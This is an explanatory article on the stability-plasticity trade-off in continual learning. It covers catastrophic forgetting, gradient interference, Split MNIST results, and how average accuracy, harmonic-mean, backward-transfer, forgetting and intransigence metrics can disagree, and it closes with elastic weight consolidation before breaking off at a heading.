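# The stability-plasticity trade-off in continual learning and how accuracy and forgetting metrics reveal it

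## Learning new tasks without losing old ones

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies models whose training data arrive in stages, each different from the last. An ordinary image classifier trains on all its pictures shuffled together, whereas a continual learner gets them task by task, with little or no access to the data from old tasks while it trains on a new one. In Split MNIST, for example, researchers take MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9, and divide it into five tasks of two digits each. A neural network might train first on 0s and 1s until it separates them almost perfectly, then on 2s and 3s alone, and so on up to 8s and 9s. With only this training, a network that is then shown a 0 and asked which of the ten digits it is will nearly always answer wrongly, usually with an 8 or a 9.

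Stability is the ability to keep performance on tasks learned earlier. Plasticity is the ability to learn the current task or a future one. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on old tasks caused by training on new ones. Stability and plasticity often conflict, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, describe a trade-off in which too much of either compromises the other. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, contrast catastrophic forgetting with loss of plasticity, in which changes left by earlier learning make a system progressively worse at learning anything further. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) starts from the same dilemma and examines whether a large language model can still improve on new data within a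 fixed budget after long training.

Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) report in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that updating a finished network on new data alone damages what it could do before. Companies therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on the old and new data together, which takes a lot of computation.

### Where the dilemma came from

The term "stability-plasticity dilemma" predates the modern field of continual learning. Van de Ven and colleagues trace it to the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg in 1982, and Carpenter and Grossberg (1986) used it as a section heading in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*. They wanted a recognition system plastic enough to learn about significant new events and stable enough to withstand irrelevant or endlessly repeated ones. They argued that a single memory system would end up either too rigid to form new categories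 or so unstable that it kept recoding the old ones. Their design added a second subsystem that detects unfamiliar input and prompts the first to open a new category for it. Carpenter and Grossberg worried mainly about irrelevant experience eroding a learned code, whereas in today's experiments the new material is just as worth learning as the old.

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that ordinary neural networks could have a severe form of the problem. They trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five passes through the twos, to 1% after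 five more passes, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually, which is why McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting catastrophic. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in a range of multilayer networks, and none of the modifications he tried eliminated it.

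Researchers had expected some loss. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors made the reasonable but mistaken guess that it would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

### Why shared weights create the conflict

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers that connect its units, and by default every task uses the same weights. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a given task. The gradient of the loss is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, so each training step moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.

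Write θ for the weights, η for the learning rate (the size of the step), and g_old and g_new for the gradients of the old and new tasks' losses. A training step on the new task takes the weights from θ to θ − η g_new. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the old loss as a straight slope near θ, gives the effect on the old task:

$$L_{old}(\theta - \eta\, g_{new}) - L_{old}(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_{old}\cdot g_{new}$$

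Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, state this expansion with its error term, which is of order η². When the two gradients point broadly the same way, their dot product is positive and a step on the new task lowers both losses, but when they point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and the step raises the loss on the old task. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call these cases transfer and interference. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) applies the same expansion to a model that takes in new knowledge, where the items the model had already mastered are most at risk when their gradients most strongly oppose the new ones.

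*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) shows this with a simple experiment that gradually changes the second of two tasks from a copy of the first to its exact reverse, where the same inputs have opposite targets. When the tasks are identical, their gradients align and the network forgets nothing; its performance on the first task may even improve slightly. Forgetting is greatest when the second task reverses the first and the gradients are opposed.

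Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss is (w − 1)² on the old task and (w + 1)² on the new one. The old loss is lowest at w = 1 and the new loss at w = −1. At w = 0.5, the gradients are −1 and 3, and their product is −3. A gradient step on the new task with learning rate 0.01 should therefore raise the old loss by about 0.03. The actual rise is 0.0309.

A well-trained model would start at w = 1, where the old loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no forgetting. Yet the step moves w to 0.96 and raises the old loss by 0.0016, because the loss curves upwards on either side of its minimum. After that, the old gradient is no longer zero and opposes the new one, and each further step raises the old loss by more than the last.

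*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this also happens in deep networks. First-order estimates captured little of the actual forgetting and sometimes had the wrong sign, while estimates that included curvature followed the early rise well. The measurements also explain why the cancellation Hinton hoped for does not happen. Nearly a tenth of the new-task update fell along the 0.06% of directions in which the old task's loss curves most steeply, and this made forgetting roughly a thousand times greater than under a random change of the same size. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. Peng, Zhang and colleagues trace it to the weights that the old task leaves behind, which confine both the sensitive directions and the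 new updates to the same small region of weight space.

So the dot product is best taken as a local description of the conflict, reliable for one small step. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) verifies to within about one per cent a related one-step formula for how much the order of two tasks matters, but treats the formula's relevance to hundreds of noisy training steps as an empirical question.

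The formula shows how protecting old tasks can limit learning on a new one. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) keep some old examples, compute the old tasks' gradients on them, and check their dot products with the new task's gradient before each step. If any is negative, they replace the step with the nearest one that conflicts with no old task. A stricter method, orthogonal gradient descent, removes from each step every component that lies along a stored old gradient. To first order, this leaves the old loss unchanged. But the new loss falls in proportion to the squared length of what remains of the step, and little remains when the tasks conflict strongly. In a Split MNIST run by Singh and colleagues, orthogonal gradient descent finished with 99.9% accuracy on the first task and 42.7% on the fifth, while plain training finished with 67.4%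 and 91.0%. The size of the trade-off depends on the method, however. Synaptic intelligence, which penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks depended on, stayed above 92% on all five tasks in the same comparison.

Giving each task its own weights would end the conflict between stability and plasticity, but it would also remove most of the benefit of learning the tasks in one model, because shared weights allow practice on one task to help with another. French observed in 1999 that the single set of shared weights that lets these networks generalise is also the root cause of their forgetting.

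### Three ways to set the test

How much a model appears to forget depends heavily on what the test requires. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings, and Split MNIST can be used for all three.

- In task-incremental learning, the model is told which task a test image belongs to and chooses only among that task's classes. Shown a 2 and told that it comes from the "2 or 3" task, it has two options.
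- In domain-incremental learning, every task has the same possible answers and the model is not told the task. With digits, the question might be whether the number is even or odd, so that 0 and 2 count as the same class.
- In class-incremental learning, each task adds classes, and the model must choose among all classes seen so far without being told the task. By the end it has to pick one digit out of ten.

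Class-incremental learning, unlike the other two settings, requires a model to distinguish between classes it learned at different stages. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, gives the example of a model that learns to tell 1 from 2 and later 7 from 8. In a class-incremental test, but not a task-incremental one, the model must also tell a 1 from a 7, even though it never saw both digits in the same stage of training.

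Four baselines help in interpreting scores in these settings. Sequential fine-tuning trains the network on each task in turn without trying to prevent forgetting, and it normally serves as the lower baseline. Joint training uses the data of all tasks together and shows what the same network can achieve when all the data is available from the start. Replay lies between these two. It stores some examples of old tasks and mixes them into training on new ones. In the terms used above, this adds an estimate of the old gradient to every step, which pulls the weights back towards values that suit the old tasks. The random classifier learns nothing and guesses uniformly among the classes seen so far, so it scores 1/C_k, where C_k is the number of classes seen by task k.

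The table gives final accuracy on Split MNIST, averaged over the five tasks, from experiments by van de Ven and colleagues. The row for the random classifier is calculated by assuming that it guesses at random among the answers each setting allows. Elastic weight consolidation is another method that limits changes to weights important for earlier tasks.

| Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
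|---|---|---|---|
| Random classifier | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

A network of the same design can classify all ten digits when it trains on them together (bottom row), so the forgetting here comes from the order of the data, not from a lack of capacity.

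On the same images, elastic weight consolidation appears to prevent forgetting almost completely under one test and not at all under another. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that methods of this type preserve the network's ability to distinguish classes within an old task, such as 0 and 1, but don't teach it to distinguish classes from different tasks, such as 1 and 2. If they are right, a low class-incremental score can result from comparisons the network never learned as well as from skills it lost.

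Joint training also does not always achieve high accuracy. On Split CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with ten tasks of ten classes of colour photographs each, it reached only 49.8% in the class-incremental setting, while replay reached 37.6% and sequential fine-tuning 7.7%. Replay's result is therefore better judged against 49.8% than against 100%.

### The accuracy table

A single final figure doesn't show when each loss occurred. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore proposed testing the model on every task's test set after it finishes learning each task, and recording the results as one row of a table. Wang and colleagues write a(k,j) for the accuracy on the test set of task j after training on tasks 1 to k. The full table includes results for tasks the model has not yet trained on, but for most purposes the entries with j no greater than k are enough. These entries form a triangle with K rows,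 where K is the number of tasks.

Each row gives the model's accuracy on the tasks at one point in training. If the numbers in a column fall from top to bottom, the model is forgetting that column's task. The diagonal entries a(1,1), a(2,2) and so on give the accuracy on each task just after the model trained on it. Researchers compute both stability and plasticity scores from this triangle.

Four hypothetical learners, with simple results invented for illustration, will make those scores easier to judge. Each learns five tasks of two classes, one after another, under class-incremental testing, so the number of possible answers grows from two to ten.

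The overwriter, which is sequential fine-tuning taken to its limit, masters the newest task and assigns every image to one of that task's two classes. The freezer learns the first task perfectly and never changes again. Meinert and colleagues point out that this is one of the ways a system can appear stable. The guesser is the random classifier. The accumulator resembles a working but imperfect method, learning every task reasonably well and gradually losing part of each. Each cell in the table below lists the accuracy in per cent on task 1, then task 2, and so on up to the newest task.

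| After task | Overwriter | Freezer | Guesser | Accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| 2 | 0, 100 | 100, 0 | 25, 25 | 75, 85 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 100 | 100, 0, 0 | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 65, 70, 81 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 12.5, 12.5, 12.5, 12.5 | 60, 62, 66, 76 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 55, 57, 60, 58, 70 |

For the accumulator, a(3,1) is 65, meaning that after three tasks it correctly classifies 65% of the first task's test images, down from 90% just after it learned that task. Over the same period, the guesser's accuracy on the first task falls from 50% to 16.7%. The guesser has learned nothing it could forget, so its accuracy falls only because there are more classes to guess among. The accumulator must also choose among more classes, so its 25-point drop may reflect both forgetting and a harder classification problem.

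## The case for judging by average accuracy alone

The simplest way to summarise the accuracy table is to take the mean of a row. Average accuracy after task k is

$$AA_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a(k,j)$$

and AA_K, the mean of the bottom row, is the final score. For the accumulator, the working but imperfect learner, the rows average 90, 80, 72, 66 and 60%, so its final score is 60%.

*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) calls average accuracy the standard metric for continual learning and treats it as a measure of the trade-off, because the mean includes both the current task (plasticity) and all earlier ones (stability). *ARROW* (2026) uses average accuracy the same way in continual reinforcement learning, where each task is an environment in which an agent learns to act. It reports the average alongside two scores based on the agent's lowest performance on each old task.

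### Two variants

The formula gives every task the same weight, however many classes it has. For tasks of unequal size, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, use a version that weights each task by its number of classes. Writing c_j for the number of classes in task j, this is

$$AA_k^{w} = \frac{1}{C_k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, a(k,j)$$

The choice of weights can determine which method scores higher. One of the sequences in their survey splits CIFAR-100 into a first task of 50 classes and ten further tasks of five classes each. Suppose one model learns the first task perfectly and nothing afterwards, while another is perfect on the last task but has forgotten the rest. If all eleven tasks are weighted equally, both models average 9.1%. If tasks are weighted by their number of classes, the first model scores 50% and the second 5%.

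Average incremental accuracy is the mean of AA_1 to AA_K, so it covers the whole sequence and not only its end. The accumulator scores 73.6%, well above its final average accuracy of 60%, because the early rows come from easier tests with fewer classes. The metric also gives task 1 the most weight, because accuracy on that task enters every row. In a sequence of five tasks, task 1 carries 46% of the total weight, compared with 4% for task 5.

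The two averages can rank methods differently. *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* (Bhat, Niesten and colleagues, 2025) lists results on ten tasks drawn from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, for several methods that store no old images. Learning without Forgetting has slightly higher final accuracy than semantic drift compensation (27.4% versus 27.2%), but a lower score (38.8% versus 40.5%) in the column marked with the usual symbol for the average over steps.

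### Why one score might be enough

Someone who uses the finished model wants correct answers. It makes no difference to them whether a wrong answer comes from knowledge the model lost or from knowledge it never acquired. If the images they submit are equally likely to come from any task, AA_K is the probability that the model classifies the next one correctly. (If they mostly submit images from recent tasks, it isn't, and a different set of weights would describe their experience better.)

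A model also can't get a high average by sacrificing either stability or plasticity. After ten equally weighted tasks, a model that is perfect on only the first task or only the newest, and scores zero on the rest, averages 10%. To score well, it must have learned most of the tasks and retained them. The accumulator's 60% average over five tasks means that it averages at least 50% on the four old ones, since the newest task can contribute at most 20 points.

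Masana and colleagues had a further reason for making average accuracy their main metric when they compared thirteen class-incremental methods. They accepted that two other scores, forgetting (an estimate of how much a model has lost on old tasks) and intransigence (a measure of its inability to learn a new one), help in understanding the stability-plasticity dilemma. But researchers had developed both scores for task-incremental tests, in which the possible answers for a given task stay the same. In a class-incremental test, accuracy on old tasks drops partly because the model must choose among all the classes seen so far, and the forgetting score wrongly includes this part of the drop.

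This is a good objection to the name of the forgetting score, but the harder choice lowers average accuracy too, as the guesser's fall from 50% to 10% shows. Average accuracy at least does not imply a cause for the fall. It is also fair for comparing methods after the same number of tasks, because they all face the same choice of classes. It is not fair for comparing a method's score after two tasks with its own score after ten, because the later choice is harder.

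Masana and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what counts as forgetting, either. Elsewhere in the survey, they list "inter-task confusion", the difficulty of separating classes from different tasks, as one cause of catastrophic forgetting. By that broader definition, a forgetting score should include some of the errors that appear only when the model must choose among all classes.

### Opposite failures with the same score

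The overwriter and the freezer fail in opposite ways, yet their average accuracies are identical at every step: 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and 20%. Their average incremental accuracy is also the same, at 45.7%. The two learners need opposite changes to improve, but a researcher couldn't tell from either metric which change each one needs.

Real networks come close to this. Masana and colleagues trained two simple baselines on ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each: sequential fine-tuning, and a network with every layer except the last frozen after the first task. Both started at 80.7%, but fine-tuning finished at 7.9% and freezing at 5.3%. A network that scored 80% on the newest task and nothing on the other nine would average about 7.9%, and the survey's plot of the fine-tuned network's answers does show a large bias towards the classes of the last task. A small change that stopped training from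 altering the output weights of old classes raised fine-tuning to 10.1% and freezing to 14.4%, reversing their order. These four final scores don't show which networks had overwritten their old tasks and which had been unable to learn new ones.

Average accuracy also becomes a weaker test of current learning as the sequence grows, because the newest task contributes only 1/k of the score. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy on each of 49 old tasks and then learns nothing from the fiftieth. Its average accuracy is 58.8%, compared with 60% if it had also reached 60% on the new task. A gap that small could easily be mistaken for noise between training runs. If the model keeps failing to learn new tasks, the score will keep falling, but only slowly.

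*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), which is mainly about whether networks can keep learning, similarly argues that average accuracy cannot isolate plasticity because it mixes performance on the current task with retention of past tasks and interference between tasks. The paper still reports average accuracy as the final result of its class-incremental experiments, in which the network learns 20 tasks. These experiments use an unusually large replay memory of 10,000 images, which is meant to keep forgetting low so that differences in the score mostly reflect plasticity. On its other benchmarks, the paper uses accuracy measured batch by batch during training. Average accuracy can therefore indicate something about one side of the trade-off if the experimenter holds the other side roughly constant.

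### One number that penalises imbalance

Some researchers have tried to keep a single score while making it sensitive to balance. Bhat, Renjith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Interference in the Knowledge Continuum through Attention-Guided Incremental Learning*, credit the most common version to Sarfraz and co-authors in 2022. It defines stability S as the mean final accuracy on all tasks but the last, and plasticity P as the mean accuracy on each task when the model first learned it:

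$$S = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} a(K,j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} a(j,j), \qquad \text{Trade-off} = \frac{2SP}{S+P}$$

The last expression is the harmonic mean, which is closer than the ordinary mean to the smaller of two numbers and is zero if either is zero. The overwriter has a plasticity of 100 and a stability of 0, so its trade-off score is 0, although its average accuracy is 20%. The accumulator has a plasticity of 80.4 and a stability of 57.5, so its trade-off score is 67.0.

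The 2025 experiments by Bhat and colleagues show the penalty. They trained several methods on five tasks of 20 CIFAR-100 classes each, using final average accuracy for their main comparisons and giving the harmonic mean in an appendix. DER++ and LiDER refine replay, while SPARC, their own method, gives each task a small sub-network and shares some weights between tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy | Stability | Plasticity | Harmonic mean |
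|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 27.8 | 12.9 | 82.4 | 22.3 |
| DER++ | 42.7 | 33.2 | 80.6 | 47.0 |
| LiDER | 42.3 | 34.3 | 77.3 | 47.5 |
| SPARC | 53.5 | 51.8 | 64.2 | 57.4 |

If replay averages 12.9% on the four old tasks, its average accuracy of 27.8% means it must score about 87% on the newest, which supplies nearly two thirds of the total. The average alone doesn't show this imbalance. Bhat and colleagues observed the same pattern in 2024, when replay and DER++ got most of their accuracy from the latest task. Replay is further behind SPARC on the harmonic mean than on average accuracy, but the two metrics rank the methods almost identically. Only DER++ and LiDER swap places, with differences of about half a point.

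SPARC has the best harmonic mean in the table and the worst plasticity. *TriRE* (2023) reports a similar result for its own method, whose high stability and low plasticity gave it the highest trade-off score of the methods compared. A high harmonic mean therefore doesn't mean that a method is both stable and plastic, and it could mislead a reader who needs a model that learns new material quickly.

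The freezer shows a different weakness, because its stability is only 25 even though it forgets nothing. S is the final accuracy on old tasks, and the freezer never learned three of the four old tasks. Both forgetting and poor initial learning therefore lower S, although poor initial learning is a failure of plasticity. The freezer's plasticity is 20, all of it from the first task, and its trade-off score is 22.2. The guesser, which answers at random, scores 13.9, higher than the overwriter, even though the overwriter masters every task it meets.

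Researchers also disagree about what should go into the harmonic mean. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, report final average accuracy and a "plasticity–stability score" among their primary metrics, but they define both components of the score differently. Their stability is 100% minus the mean drop in accuracy on old tasks between first learning and the end. Their plasticity is the accuracy gained on each new task as a share of the possible gain, averaged from the second task onwards. For example, if training raises accuracy on a task from 20% to 60%, that task scores 50%, because the model gained 40 of the 80 points available.

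The next table applies both definitions to the four hypothetical learners. It assumes that no learner can predict a class before its task arrives, so accuracy on each new task starts at zero. Stability and plasticity are in brackets after each score.

| Learner | Average accuracy | Harmonic mean, Sarfraz's definition | Harmonic mean, definition of Vahedifar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriter | 20 | 0 (0, 100) | 0 (0, 100) |
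| Freezer | 20 | 22.2 (25, 20) | 0 (100, 0) |
| Guesser | 10 | 13.9 (10, 22.8) | 26.9 (84.0, 16.0) |
| Accumulator | 60 | 67.0 (57.5, 80.4) | 76.2 (74.5, 78.0) |

The newer definition describes the freezer more sensibly, as perfectly stable and not plastic at all. But it still gives the overwriter and the freezer the same score, and it ranks the guesser above both. Switching to it also raises the accumulator's score by nine points without any change in the accumulator's behaviour, so harmonic means from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula.

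The plasticity–stability score is a harmonic mean, so swapping the values of plasticity and stability leaves it unchanged. Two methods in the CIFAR-100 results of Vahedifar and colleagues nearly mirror each other in this way. Under class-incremental testing, their method finishes with an average accuracy of 33.2% and Shapley Neuron Value with 34.3%, and both have a plasticity–stability score of 59.2. Yet their method loses an average of 52.4 points on old tasks, compared with 24.2 for Shapley Neuron Value. The formulas imply that their method has a stability of about 48 and a plasticity of about 78, while Shapley Neuron Value has about 76 and 49. Their method is therefore much better at learning new tasks and much worse at retaining old ones, although the two methods have nearly the same average accuracy and plasticity–stability score.

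## Separate scores for retention and learning

A researcher needs at least two numbers to tell two such methods apart, one for how well a model learns each task and one for how much of that learning it keeps. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato made this case in 2017, when most papers on sequences of tasks reported only average accuracy. They kept average accuracy and added two scores for transfer, the effect that training on one task has on performance on another. They argued that if two models have similar average accuracy, the one with better transfer scores is preferable.

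### Learning accuracy, backward transfer and forgetting

Learning accuracy (LA), a name that Riemer and colleagues used in 2018, is the same quantity as the plasticity P in Sarfraz's harmonic mean: the mean accuracy on each task just after the model trained on it. Backward transfer (BWT), one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's two scores, is the mean change on old tasks between that point and the end of the sequence:

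$$BWT = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\big[a(K,j) - a(j,j)\big]$$

A negative value means that the model lost accuracy on its old tasks, and a positive value means that later training improved them.

Average forgetting (AF) comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. It measures the drop from each task's best past accuracy instead of its first:

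$$AF = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\Big[\max_{j \le l < K} a(l,j) - a(K,j)\Big]$$

Chaudhry and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical model whose accuracy on task 1 is 70% after the first task and 80%, 60% and 50% after the next three. Its accuracy falls 30 points from the peak but only 20 from the first score, which is the baseline for backward transfer. They prefer to measure forgetting from the peak because they want an evaluation to reflect that learning the second task improved accuracy on the first before later tasks reduced it.

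The forgetting score alone doesn't reflect this either. A model that scored 80, 70, 60 and 50% would also have a forgetting of 30 points, even though its accuracy never rose. Detecting the rise requires both scores, because AF plus BWT is the average height of the peak above the first score, which is 10 points in the original example. The peak is also more sensitive to noise. If accuracy on an old task fluctuates by a point or two between tests, its highest past value will tend to lie above its true level. AF will then be positive on average even though the model has lost nothing, while BWT will average about zero.

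The table gives these scores for the four hypothetical learners. None of them ever improves on an old task, so AF is BWT with the sign reversed.

| Learner | Learning accuracy | Backward transfer | Average forgetting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriter | 100 | −100 | 100 | 20 |
| Freezer | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Guesser | 22.8 | −16.0 | 16.0 | 10 |
| Accumulator | 80.4 | −25.5 | 25.5 | 60 |

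The overwriter and the freezer tie on average accuracy but are at opposite ends of the retention and learning scales. From these two scores, a researcher could tell that the overwriter needs protection for its old tasks and that the freezer needs to learn new ones.

### How the scores add up to average accuracy

A model's final accuracy on a task equals its accuracy just after training on that task plus the change since then. Averaged over all K tasks, the final accuracies give AA_K and the first accuracies give LA. The changes add up to (K − 1) times BWT, because the newest task has had no time to change. Dividing by K gives

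$$AA_K = LA + \frac{K-1}{K}\,BWT$$

For the accumulator, this gives 80.4 − 0.8 × 25.5 = 60. Using AF in place of BWT gives a lower bound, AA_K ≥ LA − ((K − 1)/K) × AF. The bound is exact when accuracy on each old task never rises above its first value.

The identity also holds in published results. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three small language models on three tasks in turn: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. The Qwen model had a learning accuracy of 57.1% and a backward transfer of +3.0 points, which implies a final average of 59.1%. The Gemma model had a learning accuracy of 44.9% and a backward transfer of −19.3 points, which implies a final average of 32.0%. Both match the reported averages.

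Readers can therefore calculate a score that a paper omits. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, a network learned 20 tasks, each with MNIST digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, sequential fine-tuning had an average accuracy of 53% and a backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes, average accuracy fell to 43% and backward transfer to −40 points. The identity implies that learning accuracy rose from about 61% to 81%. The extra training greatly increased both learning and forgetting, but average accuracy shows only a ten-point fall.

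### Comparing what a model learned with a reference

Learning accuracy partly reflects what a model could already do before training. Qwen solved 49.0% of the arithmetic test problems just before training on arithmetic and 37.9% just after. Training had made the model worse at the task, which nobody could tell from the 37.9% alone. Paula and colleagues therefore also report the change in accuracy from just before to just after each round of training. On arithmetic, this change was negative for all three models.

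Learning accuracy also tends to be low for every method when the tasks are hard. Chaudhry and colleagues' measure of learning, intransigence, allows for this by comparing the model with joint training:

$$I_k = a^*_k - a(k,k)$$

Here a*_k is the accuracy on task k of a reference model trained jointly on the data of tasks 1 to k. Lower intransigence is better, and zero means that the continual learner did as well on the new task as the reference. In a class-incremental test, both models choose among the same classes, so having more classes to choose from can lower both accuracies. If joint training scored 95% on every new task in the accumulator's sequence, the accumulator's intransigence would rise from 5 points on task 1 to 25 on task 5, and the growing number of classes could not explain the rise. A drawback is that each task needs a separate joint-training run, although Chaudhry and colleagues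 allow an approximate reference when that takes too much computation.

A model can match its reference and still be inaccurate. *Feature Aggregation for Efficient Continual Learning of Complex Facial Expressions* (Geoffroy, Maumy and Prevost, 2025) fits a separate statistical model to each new class of expression. No class affects how the system learns another, so it makes little difference whether the classes arrive in stages or all at once, and intransigence stays at or near zero. Yet the best version ends with an average accuracy of 57.5%, and only 37.8% on a group of expressions that mix anger with other emotions.

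Forward transfer (FWT), Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's other score, measures whether earlier tasks help with a task on which the model has not yet trained:

$$FWT = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\big[a(j-1,j) - b_j\big]$$

The baseline b_j is a randomly initialised network's accuracy on task j. Paula and colleagues use the original pretrained model as the baseline instead. By their measure, training on the bank statements and science questions raised Qwen's arithmetic accuracy by 11.9 points, from 37.1% to 49.0%, before any arithmetic training. The arithmetic training then reversed nearly all of this gain. Forward transfer is of little use in class-incremental tests, because a model can't be expected to recognise a class it has never been trained on.

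### One name for several quantities

Papers use the name "forward transfer" for several different quantities, so readers need to check the formula. The survey by Wang and colleagues takes the continual learner's accuracy on a task after training on it and subtracts the accuracy of a model trained on that task alone. The result measures plasticity and is closer to intransigence than to the original forward transfer. *ARROW* makes a similar comparison but divides the difference by the single-task result. *NIRANTAR* (2025), a study of speech recognition, uses sequential fine-tuning as its baseline and compares error rates.

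Two other papers calculate forward transfer from accuracy on a task before training on it, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did, but change the baseline. *FreeMOCA* (2026), which is about detecting and classifying malware, subtracts nothing. *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* (2025) subtracts the accuracy of a model trained on the task from scratch. Forward transfer will usually be negative under that formula, because it compares a model that hasn't trained on the task with one that has.

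To see how much this matters, suppose an untrained network scores 10% on some task. A continual learner scores 30% just before training on the task and 85% just after. A model trained on this task alone scores 80%, and sequential fine-tuning scores 83%. The same learner then gets six different results:

| Definition | Calculation | "Forward transfer" |
|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | 30 − 10 | +20 points |
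| *FreeMOCA* | 30 | 30% |
| *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning* | 30 − 80 | −50 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 85 − 80 | +5 points |
| *ARROW* | (85 − 80) / 80 | +6% |
| *NIRANTAR* | 17 − 15 (error rates) | +2 points |

Definitions of backward transfer vary less, but they also differ between papers. *FreeMOCA* averages the accuracy changes measured after every task, not only those at the end. This gives the accumulator −22.5 instead of −25.5, and the score is no longer directly related to final average accuracy. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reverses the sign and calls the result "negative backward transfer", so lower values are better.

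Even so, separate scores are now standard in much of the field. Wang and colleagues' survey groups metrics into overall performance, memory stability (average forgetting and backward transfer) and learning plasticity (intransigence and forward transfer). Geoffroy and colleagues use the same grouping in their evaluation. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines learning accuracy, backward transfer, average forgetting and intransigence, with intransigence averaged over all tasks.

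### How elastic weight consolidation works

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a useful test case for these scores, because its purpose is to prevent forgetting without stopping new learning. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it as a penalty on changes to weights that matter for old tasks. After the network has learned task A, it trains on task B by minimising

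$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,d_i^2$$

Here L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, d_i is the distance of weight i from its value after task A, F_i is the estimated importance of that weight to task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. F_i comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the network's output. Near a minimum of task A's loss, it approximates the curvature of that loss.

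The single-weight model from earlier shows what λ does. Its old loss is (w − 1)² and its new loss is (w + 1)². The old loss has a curvature of 2, so the penalty is λ(w − 1)², and training settles at w = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). When λ is 0, w moves to −1, where the new loss is 0 and the old loss is 4. When λ is 1, w settles at 0 and both losses are 1. When λ is 9, w settles at 0.8, where the old loss is 0.04 and the new loss is 3.24.

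In a model with one weight, λ only determines which task the model does worse on. A large network may have many weights that matter little to the old task, and EWC lets these change relatively freely to learn the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on MNIST tasks, each with the images' pixels rearranged differently. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first.

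EWC is still a common baseline, but *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) found that papers rarely explain how they calculate F_i. Van de Ven compared five methods. On CIFAR-10 images split into five tasks, with the task given at test time, EWC reached 84.9% accuracy with the exact calculation and 83.4% with what is probably the most common approximation, compared with 69.5% without EWC. The best value of λ also differed greatly between methods, so a value copied from another paper may work badly. Van de Ven concludes that many published EWC results could probably be better.

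### EWC in the 2018 experiment

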